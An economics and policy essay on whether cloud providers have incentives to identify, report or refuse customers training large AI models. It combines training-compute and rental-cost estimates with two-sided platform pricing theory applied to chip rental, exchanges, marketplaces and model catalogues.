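# Do cloud providers have reason to police AI training? Platform pricing theory and compute governance

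## Why regulators look to cloud providers, and what a large training run is

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the chips and data centres it needs. Part of it concerns cloud providers, companies that rent out computing capacity over a network. Since 2023, governments and researchers in several countries have proposed that these companies identify customers who train large AI models, report them to the authorities, and in some cases refuse to serve them. Some proposals have become binding rules. These measures give private companies a policing job whose benefits go mostly to third parties.

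Economists have long studied two-sided platforms, which are businesses that connect two groups of people, such as payment card networks and online marketplaces. They have worked out in some detail how these businesses set prices and when they will remove customers who do harm. Cloud providers resemble these platforms only in some respects. How far the theory applies to them depends on what they sell and what large AI developers buy from them.

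### Renting computers

The usual definition of cloud computing comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) describes a shared pool of computing resources that customers reach over a network, taking up and releasing capacity as they need. It distinguishes three kinds of service by how much the customer controls. With software as a service, customers use a finished program, such as web-based email. With platform as a service, they run their own applications in an environment that the provider maintains. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), they rent processing, storage and networking and can run any software on them, including operating systems. AI developers who train on rented chips usually use IaaS.

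Some details of the definition matter for policing. Cloud systems meter each customer's use, mostly for billing. An IaaS customer may run whatever it likes, so the meter shows how much computing the customer has used but reveals little about the purpose. The service is also self-service, so a customer can start renting without speaking to anyone at the provider.

Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud providers, among them Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Both serve the leading AI developers. According to estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's use of computing, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). At the end of 2025, OpenAI was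 using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick for computing power, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to parent companies with very large chip fleets of their own. SpaceX trains its own models and also rents chips to competitors.

### The size of a training run

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, the developer feeds the model text in batches and adjusts the parameters after each one so that the model predicts the text better. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word). Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs that used more than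 10^26 operations.

How long this takes depends on the number of chips, their peak speed, and their utilisation, which is the share of the peak that they reach in practice:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so 40% is a reasonable working figure for utilisation. At that rate, each chip does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. That is about 7,900 years on one H100, or about 96 days on 30,000 of them.

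A developer could train on fewer chips for longer, but only up to a point. If the release date is fixed, starting earlier allows more training time but means using the older chips and methods available at the start. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L is worth L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that each year training methods become about 3 times as efficient and chips provide about 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. That makes g the natural logarithm of 4.05, or about 1.4 a year, and the longest sensible run 8.6 months. The inputs are uncertain, and Epoch AI gives a range of about 6 to 14 months. A run of 10^26 operations lasting 8.6 months still requires about 11,000 H100s.

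The H100 is now an old chip. Its successor, the B200 from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, has a peak of roughly 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second at the same precision, so the same run takes about 31 million chip-hours, or 43 days on 30,000 chips. The cost depends a good deal on the provider. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, in the version that applied until October 2026, listed short-term reservations at $5.19 an hour for an H100 in the United States and $12.36 for a B200. Neoclouds charge less for the H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of their actual deals stood at $2.74 in mid-October. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut its hourly rate for smaller clusters of Blackwell chips to between $10 and $12 in late November.

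| Chip and hourly price | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Days on 30,000 chips | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2.74 (EconoTimes) | 69 million | 96 | $190 million |
| H100 at $5.19 (AWS) | 69 million | 96 | $360 million |
| B200 at $12.36 (AWS) | 31 million | 43 | $381 million |
| Blackwell at $10–12 (Parekh), at the B200's speed | 31 million | 43 | $309–370 million |

At AWS list prices, the newer chip saves time but not money, since it is a little over twice as fast and costs a little over twice as much. The totals are rough and go out of date quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) reports that AWS was asking $5.97 by October. At that price, the second row would total $415 million. Still, the order of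 magnitude seems right. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates for the most expensive runs to date, which are now in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Those estimates spread the cost of hardware and energy over the run, which should come to less than the price of renting the chips.

Customers don't buy this much computing through a self-service order. AWS (2026) lets a customer reserve at most 64 machines at a time, for up to six months. With eight B200s per machine, that is 512 chips, which could perform about 7 × 10^24 operations in six months, a fourteenth of what the run needs. A customer could try to combine several reservations, but in practice anyone who wants 30,000 chips has to negotiate with the provider, who will then know who the customer is. For example, Parekh reports that Anthropic has been leasing a cluster of about 50,000 H200s from SpaceX and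 will not renew the lease. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so that cluster could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 58 days.

Training runs have now passed 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimated that the largest run known by mid-2026, for SpaceX's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26. It also found that the computing used to train frontier language models had grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

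### The case for working through providers

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), AI policy researchers Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues make the fullest case for giving cloud providers a regulatory role. They point out that governments have begun to place duties on AI developers but mostly learn what developers are doing from the developers themselves, who may have reason not to be fully truthful. A cloud provider gives governments a second source of information, and it can also act because it controls the machines.

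Much of their argument is that few companies can host a frontier training run, far fewer than there are banks, and that each typically serves several AI developers, so a regulator can reach most of the field through a handful of providers. A rule that applies only above some very large amount of computing leaves students, small firms and ordinary business customers alone. Providers also already hold much of the necessary information, since they record who rents what to bill customers and manage their data centres.

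There is also precedent for having companies police their customers. Airlines keep passenger records, verify identities and deny boarding to some travellers. Banks must check who their customers are and watch for money laundering, and cloud providers already have legal duties concerning images of child sexual abuse. Heim and colleagues also prefer regulating through cloud providers to export controls on chips, which they consider blunter, because a provider can adjust or withdraw access to a rented chip at any time.

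Parts of this account are out of date. Heim and colleagues wrote that training a large system required chips in one place. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters, and that OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. A single provider may run all the clusters, but the technique makes it more plausible that a customer could divide a run among providers so that none sees the whole. And if frontier runs keep growing, a fixed threshold such as 10^26 will cover more and more customers far from the frontier.

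The argument from large purchases is also stronger for some customers than for others. An order for 30,000 chips from an unknown company stands out, but that is less than 2% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. About half of OpenAI's computing that year went to serving users. It could complete a training run of 10^26 operations on the chips it already uses, without placing a new order.

### Four roles

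Heim and colleagues propose that providers act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. The roles differ a good deal in what they demand.

As a securer, the provider protects the developer's work from thieves, above all the model's weights (its trained parameters), because anyone who copies the weights has the model. This protection includes locks, guards, firewalls and the separation of one customer's machines from another's. Heim and colleagues judge that present measures, if customers also do their part, are probably enough against opportunists but inadequate against a skilled, patient and well-funded attacker.

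Record keeping is largely passive and means retaining information about who the customers are and how much computing they use. The records would let governments follow AI development and tie accounts to real people and companies. After an incident, they would help investigators work out who built the system responsible. In many cases, Heim and colleagues would have the provider keep the records and release them only when a law or a warrant requires it.

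A provider acting as a verifier checks what its customers declare. Suppose a customer declares that it is training several small models, each below the reporting threshold. The provider compares the declaration with the pattern of use on its machines, asks for an explanation if the two do not match, and passes the case to the regulator if the explanation is poor. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for the riskiest. They think providers could already confirm identities, recognise a very large training run and estimate its size, although they concede that customers might find ways to disguise one. A provider cannot currently establish what data went into a model, or whether its developer tested it for dangerous abilities, without looking at the customer's code and data.

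A cloud provider can enforce rules by refusing or limiting service. It could withhold chips until a developer proves that it has notified the government, slow a suspicious job during an investigation, or close the account, which providers already do routinely. Heim and colleagues distinguish enforcement from verification because the grounds for refusing service may come from elsewhere, such as the police, and because a regulator may respond to a violation with a milder measure than cutting off access.

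They call their proposal a conceptual model, not a finished policy, and they warn that developers may move to countries with looser rules unless governments act together.

### Harm to outsiders

A hypothetical case shows why providers might not take on all this by themselves. A little-known company rents 30,000 chips from a neocloud for three months, trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and sells access to anyone. A criminal gang uses the model to break into a hospital group's network, encrypts the patient records and demands a ransom, and surgeons have to cancel operations. The developer has paid its rent in full and the neocloud has made a profit, but the hospitals and their patients had no dealings with either company. Economists call such damage an external cost, or third-party harm, and the price of a chip-hour does not include it.

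In a made-up example, a developer pays a cloud provider $250 million in rent, and serving the developer costs the provider $200 million, leaving a profit of $50 million. If the model has a 2% chance of doing $5 billion of damage to outsiders, the expected harm is $100 million. Refusing the developer would make the provider $50 million worse off but everyone taken together $50 million better off, leaving aside what the developer stands to gain.

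The attack comes months after the training run ends. By then the developer may have copied the weights to someone else's machines, so closing the original account would not stop it. The provider has the most power to prevent the harm during the run, when nobody has been harmed yet and the evidence against the customer is weakest.

Only some of the four roles conflict with the provider's interests. Customers want security and will pay for it, as Heim and colleagues point out, and providers already keep many of the necessary records for billing. But verification costs money and may annoy honest customers who value their privacy, and enforcement means giving up rental income. The parallel with banks and airlines gives little reason to expect providers to act voluntarily, since those companies check their customers because the law requires it. Would a profit-seeking cloud provider do this job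 without being told to, and would it do it well if told?

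## How a platform with two groups of customers sets its prices

A company that turns a customer away loses the customer's payment and saves the cost of serving them. A platform may lose more than that, because one customer's presence can attract others. In the early 2000s, economists worked out how this changes platforms' prices, mostly with payment cards, newspapers and video games in mind.

A card network such as American Express serves shoppers and shops. Shoppers want a card that many shops accept, and shops want to accept a card that many shoppers carry. When a new member joins one group, the gain or loss to the other group is called a cross-side network effect. The network can charge both groups and has to decide how much each should pay.

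*Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2003) lists businesses that earn their profit from one group of customers and little or nothing from the other. Newspapers and free television channels earn theirs from advertisers, and shopping centres give shoppers free parking and charge the shops. In this arrangement, called a cross-subsidy, the business charges one group a low or negative price and funds it with the money that group's presence brings in from the other. Similar products can have opposite arrangements. Console makers sold consoles cheaply and earned their money from game developers, while operating system makers helped developers and charged users.

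### When the split of the price matters

Nearly every market brings buyers and sellers together, so a useful definition of a two-sided platform has to be narrower. Rochet and Tirole (2005) proposed a test in *Two-Sided Markets*, a later survey of the field. Suppose the platform charges the buyer a_B and the seller a_S each time they interact, for a total price of a_B + a_S. The market is two-sided if shifting part of the charge from one side to the other, while keeping the total constant, changes the volume of transactions. Otherwise, it is one-sided.

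A hypothetical card network charges $1 per payment in total. Paying by card instead of cash is worth between nothing and $1 to a shopper and between nothing and $2 to a shop, with every value in the range equally common. Shops may not charge card users extra. If each side pays 50 cents, half the shoppers and three-quarters of the shops take part, so 37.5% of possible payments go by card. If the shops pay the whole dollar, every shopper and half the shops take part, and the share rises to 50%. If the shoppers pay the whole dollar, nobody uses the card.

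Sales tax works differently. The customer ends up paying the same amount whether the law collects the tax from the shop or from the customer, because the shelf price adjusts. Similarly, when a power grid charges generators for putting electricity in and large customers for taking it out, only the sum of the charges affects the deal that generators and customers negotiate directly with each other.

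These cases suggest a link with the Coase theorem, which holds that if property rights are clear and tradeable, there are no transaction costs and everybody has the same information, people will bargain until no further joint gain is possible. Under these conditions, a buyer and a seller would settle between themselves who bears the platform's fee, so it would not matter how the platform divided the fee between them. A market can therefore be two-sided only if the theorem does not apply.

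But Rochet and Tirole show that a failure of bargaining is not enough to make a market two-sided. Suppose an item costs the seller $50 to supply and is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to the buyer, and only the buyer knows the amount. The platform charges $10 per sale. The seller's most profitable price is $80 if the seller pays the fee and $70 if the buyer pays it. Either way, the buyer spends $80 in total and the chance of a sale is 20%. Bargaining fails here, since a buyer who values the item at $75 goes without it even though the item and the fee together cost only $60. Yet the market is one-sided, because moving the fee from one party to the other changes neither the buyer's total cost nor the chance of a sale.

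The split matters only if something prevents one side from passing its fee on to the other. Sometimes the two sides don't pay each other, as with two people on a telephone call. A website that pays for its traffic can't practically collect a fraction of a cent from each visitor. In other cases the platform forbids passing on the fee. Card networks have barred shops from charging card users more, and Apple capped the price of a song for the iPod at 99 cents.

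### Fees for using and fees for joining

The per-transaction charges in these examples are usage fees. A platform can also charge a membership fee, which is the same however much the member uses the platform. American Express charges the shop a cut of each sale and the cardholder a yearly fee. Console makers have charged developers a fee for the software kits they need and a royalty on every copy of a game sold. Microsoft has sold Windows for a single payment and charged nothing per use.

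The split of membership fees between buyers and sellers almost always matters, because both have already paid to join by the time they deal with each other, and neither can recover that money through the price they agree on. The split doesn't matter to groups that decide together, such as a family joining a tennis club, because they care only about the total bill.

Platforms often rely on membership fees because they cannot observe or control the transactions between their customers. A dating agency, for example, does not know how its clients' dates went. Companies that meet on a trading exchange may later trade directly and avoid its fees.

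The definition has some odd results, such as formally classing an ordinary manufacturer as a two-sided platform. If the manufacturer cuts wages and prices by the same amount, it changes how much labour and how many buyers it attracts, and its customers will not compensate its workers for the lower wages. Rochet and Tirole reply that a competitive firm has almost no room to adjust wages and prices in this way, because workers would leave for other employers if it cut wages and customers would leave if it raised prices.

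Many economists instead call a market two-sided whenever there are cross-side network effects, but these depend partly on the platform's prices. If a platform charged its members exactly what each interaction was worth to them, they would no longer care how many people were on the other side. *Two-sided Markets, Pricing, and Network Effects* (Jullien, Pavan and Rysman, 2021) treats two-sidedness as a matter of degree and partly as a business decision. A shop that buys and resells goods is less of a platform than a marketplace where the same suppliers sell directly to customers. This view suits companies with several lines of business, such as cloud providers, because each line can be two-sided to a different degree.

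### Two pricing rules

Rochet and Tirole's model of 2003 has only usage fees. Users differ in how much an interaction is worth to them, and each interaction costs the platform c. If D_i is the share of side i that is willing to take part at price p_i, a platform without competitors earns

profit = (p_i + p_j − c) × D_i × D_j

and its best prices satisfy

(p_i − (c − p_j)) / p_i = 1/η_i

Here η_i is the elasticity of demand on side i, the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. An ordinary monopolist follows the same rule with c in place of c − p_j, so it charges further above cost when its customers react less to price. The platform subtracts p_j from its cost because, if it loses a transaction by charging side i too much, it saves c but also loses the p_j that the other side would have paid.

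The net cost c − p_j can be negative. In the card example, suppose that processing a payment costs nothing and shops pay $1 per payment. The network's net cost of a shopper's payment is then minus $1, and it makes sense to let shoppers use the card free. These are the network's best prices, and it can no longer gain volume by moving a cent from one side's price to the other's.

Armstrong (2005), in *Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, analysed platforms that charge for membership. In the simplest case, everyone on side j gets the same benefit b_j from each member on side i, and people differ only in how much they value joining for its own sake. Let A_i be the membership fee, C_i the cost of serving a member and N_j the number of members on the other side. Then

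(A_i − (C_i − b_j × N_j)) / A_i = 1/η_i

with the elasticity measured while the other side's membership stays constant. The cost of serving a member now falls by b_j × N_j, which is the benefit that the member brings to the whole of the other side. The platform can collect this benefit: when one more person joins side i, it can raise the fee of each of the N_j members by b_j without losing any of them.

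The top of the fraction, A_i − C_i + b_j × N_j, is the member's total margin, which is price minus cost, plus what the platform earns from other customers because the member is there. A platform that refuses a member gives up this total margin, which can be large even if the member pays very little.

Both rules link the two prices. If a newspaper can earn more from advertisers, each reader becomes more valuable to it and the price of the newspaper tends to fall. Rochet and Tirole call this the topsy-turvy principle, and Jullien and colleagues report that empirical studies have found it in various industries. Platforms also give better terms to customers whom the other side particularly wants to reach.

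### An example with numbers

Peitz (2024), in *The Economic Theory of Two-Sided Platforms*, sets out a simple model in which people join if the platform is worth more to them than their best alternative. Leave out all costs, and suppose that group b cares how many people are in group a but not the other way round. Membership is then

n_a = 1 − A_a

n_b = 1 + β × n_a − A_b

where n_a and n_b are in thousands of people and the fees A_a and A_b are in dollars. The number β is the strength of the network effect: each thousand members of group a make the platform worth β dollars more to every member of group b.

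The platform maximises A_a × n_a + A_b × n_b. For any given n_a, its best fee for group b is (1 + β × n_a)/2. Substituting that into the profit and choosing the best fee for group a gives

A_a = (1 − β)/(2 − β) and A_b = 1/(2 − β)

| Network effect β | Fee for group a | Fee for group b | Members in each group | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.50 | $0.50 | 500 | $500 |
| 1 | $0 | $1.00 | 1,000 | $1,000 |
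| 1.2 | −$0.25 | $1.25 | 1,250 | $1,250 |

Without a network effect, the platform is selling two separate products at 50 cents each. When β is 1, it lets group a join for free and charges group b $1. A manager who overlooked the connection and kept charging group a 50 cents would do best to charge group b 75 cents, and would earn $812.50 instead of $1,000.

When β is 1.2, the platform pays people in group a 25 cents each to join. Only 1,000 would join for free, because the others have better alternatives, and the payment attracts another 250. The platform loses $312.50 on group a and collects $1,562.50 from group b. Each member of group a is worth an extra 0.12 cents to each of the 1,250 members of group b, or $1.50 in total. The platform's total margin on that member is therefore −$0.25 + $1.50 = $1.25. It would lose as much by turning the member away as by losing someone in group b who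 pays $1.25.

A platform can set prices like these only if it is free to charge less than cost, which may be illegal or impractical. Peitz adds that members of one group have to be able to see what the other group pays. People who buy phones, for instance, may not know what the app store charges developers. If they don't, they can't respond to a change in that charge, and the company that runs the store is tempted to set it higher than is good for its own profits.

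The example also assumes that people expect the platform to succeed. A new platform may attract nobody, because each group is waiting for the other. The usual remedy is to make joining so cheap for one group that it will join even without the other, and then charge the other group for access to it. According to Peitz, a monopolist tends to subsidise the group that matters more to the other, regardless of which group is larger.

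### Customers who use several platforms

How competition changes these prices depends on whether customers use one platform (single-home) or several at once (multi-home). Someone who reads one newspaper single-homes, while an advertiser that buys space in every newspaper multi-homes. An AI developer that rents from several cloud providers also multi-homes.

If both groups single-home, platforms compete for both. Belleflamme and Peitz (2018), in *Platform Competition*, work through Armstrong's model of this case, with two similar platforms serving buyers and sellers. The fee for sellers comes to

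fee = cost of serving a seller + τ − benefit of a seller to a buyer

where τ measures how strongly sellers prefer one platform to the other. Strong preferences let the platforms charge more. Network effects make them charge less, since each new seller helps to win buyers from the rival. Both platforms end up with lower profits when network effects are stronger, whereas the monopolist in the earlier example gained from them.

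If one group multi-homes, the result is often what Armstrong called a competitive bottleneck. An advertiser who wants to reach people who read only one newspaper has to buy space in that newspaper. The newspaper therefore has a monopoly over access to those readers and can charge advertisers high prices. But it still has to compete for the readers, so it uses much of the advertising revenue to keep its price to them low.

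This example is adapted from Rochet and Tirole, with numbers added. Two identical platforms connect a buyer with sellers. Each connection is worth $3 to the buyer and $2 to the seller, and costs the platform $1. The buyer can join both platforms for free, but a seller must spend money to adapt its product to each platform and so chooses one. Each platform can charge the buyer the full $3 for access to its sellers. Competition for sellers then forces the platforms to pay sellers $2 per connection. The seller gains $4 per connection, before the cost of adapting its product. The platforms gain nothing, and neither does the buyer, despite being able to use both.

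*Two-sided markets, competitive bottlenecks and exclusive contracts* shows that a bottleneck can develop without anyone imposing it. If sellers see the platforms as interchangeable but buyers prefer one to another, the platforms compete by subsidising buyers. Sellers choose to join more than one platform (multi-home), even though the platforms' fees leave them none of the gains from trade.

Customers who multi-home do not always pay higher prices than they would if they had to choose one platform. Belleflamme and Peitz point to personal computers, where most users have a single operating system and pay for it, while developers write for several systems and pay little or nothing. One reason is that customers who can join both platforms compare each with not joining it, rather than with its rival. A price cut may then attract more customers than it would if they had to choose. Suppose there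 are no network effects, serving a customer costs nothing, membership is worth $1.80 before any allowance for preferences, and τ is $1. Customers who must choose one platform pay $1, and customers who can join both pay 90 cents for each one they join.

Multi-homing in one group can also help the other group bargain. When Visa lowers its charge to shops, a shop is more tempted to stop accepting American Express if most American Express customers also carry a Visa card. If those customers carried only American Express, the shop would risk losing their business. Rochet and Tirole call it steering when a platform cuts its price to draw shops away from a rival.

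### Why the marginal customer counts most

A platform that charges everyone in a group the same fee cannot collect the full benefit that its members get from one another. *A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms* (Weyl 2009, published 2010) traces this to the marginal users, who are only just willing to stay at the current price.

Suppose 100 buyers each pay a platform $60. Ninety would pay a good deal more, but ten would leave if the fee rose at all. A new seller asks to join. Its presence would be worth $5 to each of the ninety and $1 to each of the ten, or $460 in total. But the platform could raise its fee by only $1 without losing the ten, so it would earn an extra $100. (Raising the fee by $5 would drive away the ten and bring in $5,850 instead of $6,100.) If attracting the seller costs $200, the platform will not do it, even though the buyers would gain more than twice that amount.

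The same applies to a seller who annoys the buyers. If the seller costs each loyal buyer $5 and each marginal buyer $1, the buyers lose $460 in all. The platform can keep them all by cutting its fee by $1, which loses it $100. It therefore has too little reason to remove the seller, even though the harm falls entirely on its own customers.

The error can go either way, depending on how loyal and marginal customers differ. Weyl suggests that American Express's most loyal cardholders care most about where they can use the card, which would lead the company to sign up too few shops. A newspaper's loyal readers may be wealthy people who dislike advertisements, while its marginal readers hardly mind them. The newspaper would then carry too many advertisements. Neither illustration is backed by data, and Weyl cites research suggesting that readers may not dislike advertisements at all. The error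 does not arise in Armstrong's model, because everybody in a group places the same value on the other group.

Market power is a separate reason a platform's prices differ from those that would be best for the platform and its members combined. Tan and Wright (2018) pointed out that Weyl's formulas describe the incentive to change a price slightly, which can be very different from the full gap between the two sets of prices.

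The earlier example shows why. If β is 0.5, the platform charges group a 33 cents and group b 67 cents, and each group has 667 members. It would be best for everyone involved if the platform paid each member of group a $1 and let group b in free, which would bring each group to 2,000 members. Group a's fee is therefore $1.33 higher under the monopolist. Only 67 cents of that is the monopolist's markup. The other 67 cents arises because group b is smaller, so each member of group a benefits fewer people.

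### Harm to people outside the platform

All of these effects fall on the platform's own customers. Weyl explicitly assumes this. Jullien and colleagues define the welfare-maximising price as the one that is best for the platform and its customers together, so even their ideal price leaves out effects on anyone else.

Weyl notes that economists could drop the assumption, and briefly considers the case where the outsiders might have joined the platform. The platform would then gain from harming them, because the harm would make staying out less attractive. For example, a burglar alarm company would gain if its alarms sent burglars to houses without one.

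Harm to outsiders who will never be customers does not affect the platform's prices. The papers do not work this out for the numerical example, so the calculation here is an addition. If β stays at 0.5 and each member of group a does $1.50 of damage to strangers, the best number of members in group a becomes zero once the strangers' losses are counted. But the platform's profit is still A_a × n_a + A_b × n_b, which does not include the damage, so it still charges group a 33 cents and admits 667 of them. They do $1,000 of damage, and the platform makes a profit of $667.

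A monopolist's high prices can limit the harm by accident. If the damage were $1 per member, 33 cents would be the ideal fee for group a, because the markup would keep out as many people as the right charge for the damage would. But the platform would not have set the fee with the damage in mind, and would charge the same if the damage doubled.

Under Armstrong's rule, harm to people outside the platform affects the platform's decisions only if it changes what a customer pays, what that customer costs to serve, or what other customers will pay because that customer is there. If it changes none of these, a customer who does great damage brings in the same total margin as one who does none, so the platform loses just as much by refusing either.

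## Which parts of a cloud business are two-sided, and what an AI developer is worth to it

A cloud provider loses more by turning away an AI developer if the developer's presence leads other customers to spend more. This effect varies between lines of business. A large provider rents out chips, runs marketplaces for other companies' software and sells access to AI models through catalogues. Smaller companies run exchanges where owners of spare chips can find renters.

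### Renting chips

Suppose a neocloud rents 10,000 chips to a developer for a training run. The developer is one side of the business, but a second side is hard to find. The people who later use the model pay the developer, and most of them will never know where it was trained. Other renters are on the same side as the developer, and Nvidia and the power company are suppliers.

Suppliers could formally count as a second side, but Rochet and Tirole regard ordinary firms in competitive markets as one-sided in effect. Chip rental is also one-sided for practical purposes, although hyperscalers evidently have some freedom over what they charge customers, since AWS's list price for an H100 is nearly twice what neoclouds get. To shift the split between customers and suppliers, a hyperscaler would also need freedom over what it pays for chips, and Nvidia has plenty of other buyers.

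Renters do affect one another when chips are scarce. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition and consumer protection regulator, obtained internal documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to study their partnerships. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) quotes a provider complaining that a few large customers on steep discounts were taking a disproportionate share of its scarce chips. In 2023, a provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips in short bursts.

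A big customer can also attract others. One provider wrote that being associated with its partner's brand had drawn in customers looking for somewhere to train large language models. When a customer attracts others of the same kind, that doesn't make the business two-sided, because there is no second group to charge. But the margin on the customers it attracts still counts toward its total margin.

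### Exchanges, marketplaces and catalogues

On an exchange for spare chips, such as Vast.ai, owners list their machines at a price and renters choose among them. Suppose a renter pays $3.00 for a chip-hour and the exchange takes 30 cents of it from the owner. If the exchange billed the renter instead, the owner could list the machine at $2.70, and the renter would still pay $3.00 in total. How the hourly fee is split between them makes no difference, just as it makes no difference whether the buyer or the seller hands over a sales tax. A fee for joining would make a difference, because charging owners $1,000 to list a machine would put off those with only a few idle hours to sell, and renters would have less to choose from.

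Hyperscalers run marketplaces where independent companies sell software that works on the provider's machines, and the provider takes a percentage of each sale. A seller that sets its own price can pass this fee on to buyers, as the owner of a chip can. The cost of joining again matters more than the fee, because sellers have to adapt their products to the provider's systems before they can sell anything. A provider that helps with this work will attract more sellers, and a wider choice of software will attract more buyers.

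Model catalogues are the part of the business closest to AI development. Amazon has Bedrock, Google's catalogue is part of Vertex AI, and Microsoft has the Azure AI Model Catalog. A company that wants to build AI into a product without training its own model picks one from the catalogue and pays according to use. For example, DoorDash, a food delivery company, uses Bedrock for the models behind its voice assistant.

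Developers also sell many of the same models directly, which can stop them from passing on the provider's fee. The FTC quotes a provider that had asked for its catalogue to match the developer's own service in several ways, including release dates, features and prices. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model directly before it was available on its partner's cloud.

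Suppose a developer charges $100 for some amount of use, both directly and in the catalogue, and the provider keeps $20 of each catalogue sale. The provider then starts keeping $25 and gives buyers $5 off. Without a clause on prices, the developer could raise its catalogue price to $105, and everyone would pay and receive the same as before. With the clause, it would have to raise its direct price too and would lose direct customers. If it stays at $100 instead, catalogue buyers pay $95 and more of them buy. The provider has then increased sales by shifting $5 of its charge from buyers to the developer, which makes the catalogue two-sided. Card networks did the same by forbidding shops to charge card users extra.

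### Who controls the sale

In *Multi-Sided Platforms*, Hagiu and Wright (2015) argue that the usual definitions of a multi-sided platform cover too many businesses. A supermarket fits these definitions, though most economists would not call it a platform. It has cross-side network effects, because suppliers want many shoppers and shoppers want well-stocked shelves. It also passes Rochet and Tirole's test, because its sales would probably change if it paid suppliers more and charged shoppers more.

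They propose two requirements instead:

- The groups deal with each other directly. They, rather than the company in the middle, control the main terms, such as price, quality and delivery.
- Each group is affiliated with the platform, meaning that its members have invested something specific to that platform in order to deal with the other group. The investment can be money, time or a lost opportunity.

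A company that controls the terms is a reseller, or an integrated firm if it employs the people who do the work. A company that only one group has joined is an input supplier. Hagiu and Wright illustrate how an input supplier differs from a platform with personal computers. Every application needs both a processor and an operating system, but application developers put a lot of work into Windows's programming tools and very little into anything specific to Intel's chips, so Windows is a platform and Intel supplies an input.

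Hagiu and Wright do not discuss cloud computing, so this paragraph extends their argument to it. A provider that rents out chips is in Intel's position. The developer may put work into making its code run on the provider's machines, especially if the provider designs its own chips, as Amazon and Google do. The people who use the finished model invest nothing in the provider. Chip rental therefore fails the affiliation test, regardless of how much competition there is. This is a firmer basis for calling it one-sided than Rochet and Tirole's remark, which relies on competition.

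An exchange that charges only by the hour is one-sided under Rochet and Tirole's test, but it is a platform under Hagiu and Wright's, because owners and renters both sign up and the owners set their own prices. Hagiu and Wright's test seems to describe the exchange better, since the business would be worthless if either group left.

Whether a catalogue is two-sided depends on who controls the sale, which is not always obvious. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that the two companies account differently for sales through cloud partners. If a customer pays $100, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that the choice has a lot to do with who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible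 for delivery, and that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions. Accounting rules are not economic definitions, but these rules depend on much the same question as Hagiu and Wright's definition. Anthropic's accounting implies that the catalogue is a marketplace where Anthropic is the seller, while OpenAI's implies that the cloud provider is more like a shop.

| Business | Does the split of fees matter? | Do both groups join and deal directly? |
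|---|---|---|
| Chip rental | Hardly | No, the provider supplies an input |
| Exchange for spare chips | Only for joining fees | Yes |
| Software marketplace | Mainly for the cost of joining | Yes, if sellers set their own terms |
| Model catalogue | Yes, if the developer can't charge more there than elsewhere | Yes, if the developer controls the sale |

A company can also be both a reseller and a platform. Hagiu and Wright mention Best Buy, an electronics chain that sold most goods itself but let Apple and Samsung run small shops inside its stores. A cloud provider does something similar when its catalogue offers its own models alongside those of outside developers.

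For a cloud provider deciding whether to refuse a developer, the money it would lose matters more than whether its business is labeled two-sided. A shop that loses a popular supplier loses the profit on that supplier's goods, and some shoppers may stop coming. A provider that resells a developer's model would likewise lose its profit on the model, and might also lose some customers.

### From the training run to the catalogue

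Chip rental on its own is one-sided, but a developer that trains a model on a provider's chips may also sell the model in that provider's catalogue. The provider's business customers pay to use the model, and the provider takes a cut. Some of them also buy storage and databases to go with it, and new customers may sign up because the model is there. Some providers told the FTC that it was important for their platforms to have the most capable models. Because of these cross-side effects, a provider may have reason to rent training chips cheaply to a developer whose model it hopes to sell.

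Take a developer that wants to rent $200 million of computing for a training run. Serving it would cost the provider $160 million, and the provider expects a profit of $60 million from selling the finished model in its catalogue. All these figures are invented. The developer's total margin is

$200 million − $160 million + $60 million = $100 million

Now suppose the developer bargains the price down to $140 million. The provider loses $20 million on the rental but still comes out $40 million ahead overall:

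$140 million − $160 million + $60 million = $40 million

The provider would lose $40 million by refusing this customer, even though the customer might look unprofitable from the rental contract alone. It would lose the same amount by refusing a customer who paid the full $200 million but sold nothing in the catalogue. The provider would break even on this customer at a price of $100 million.

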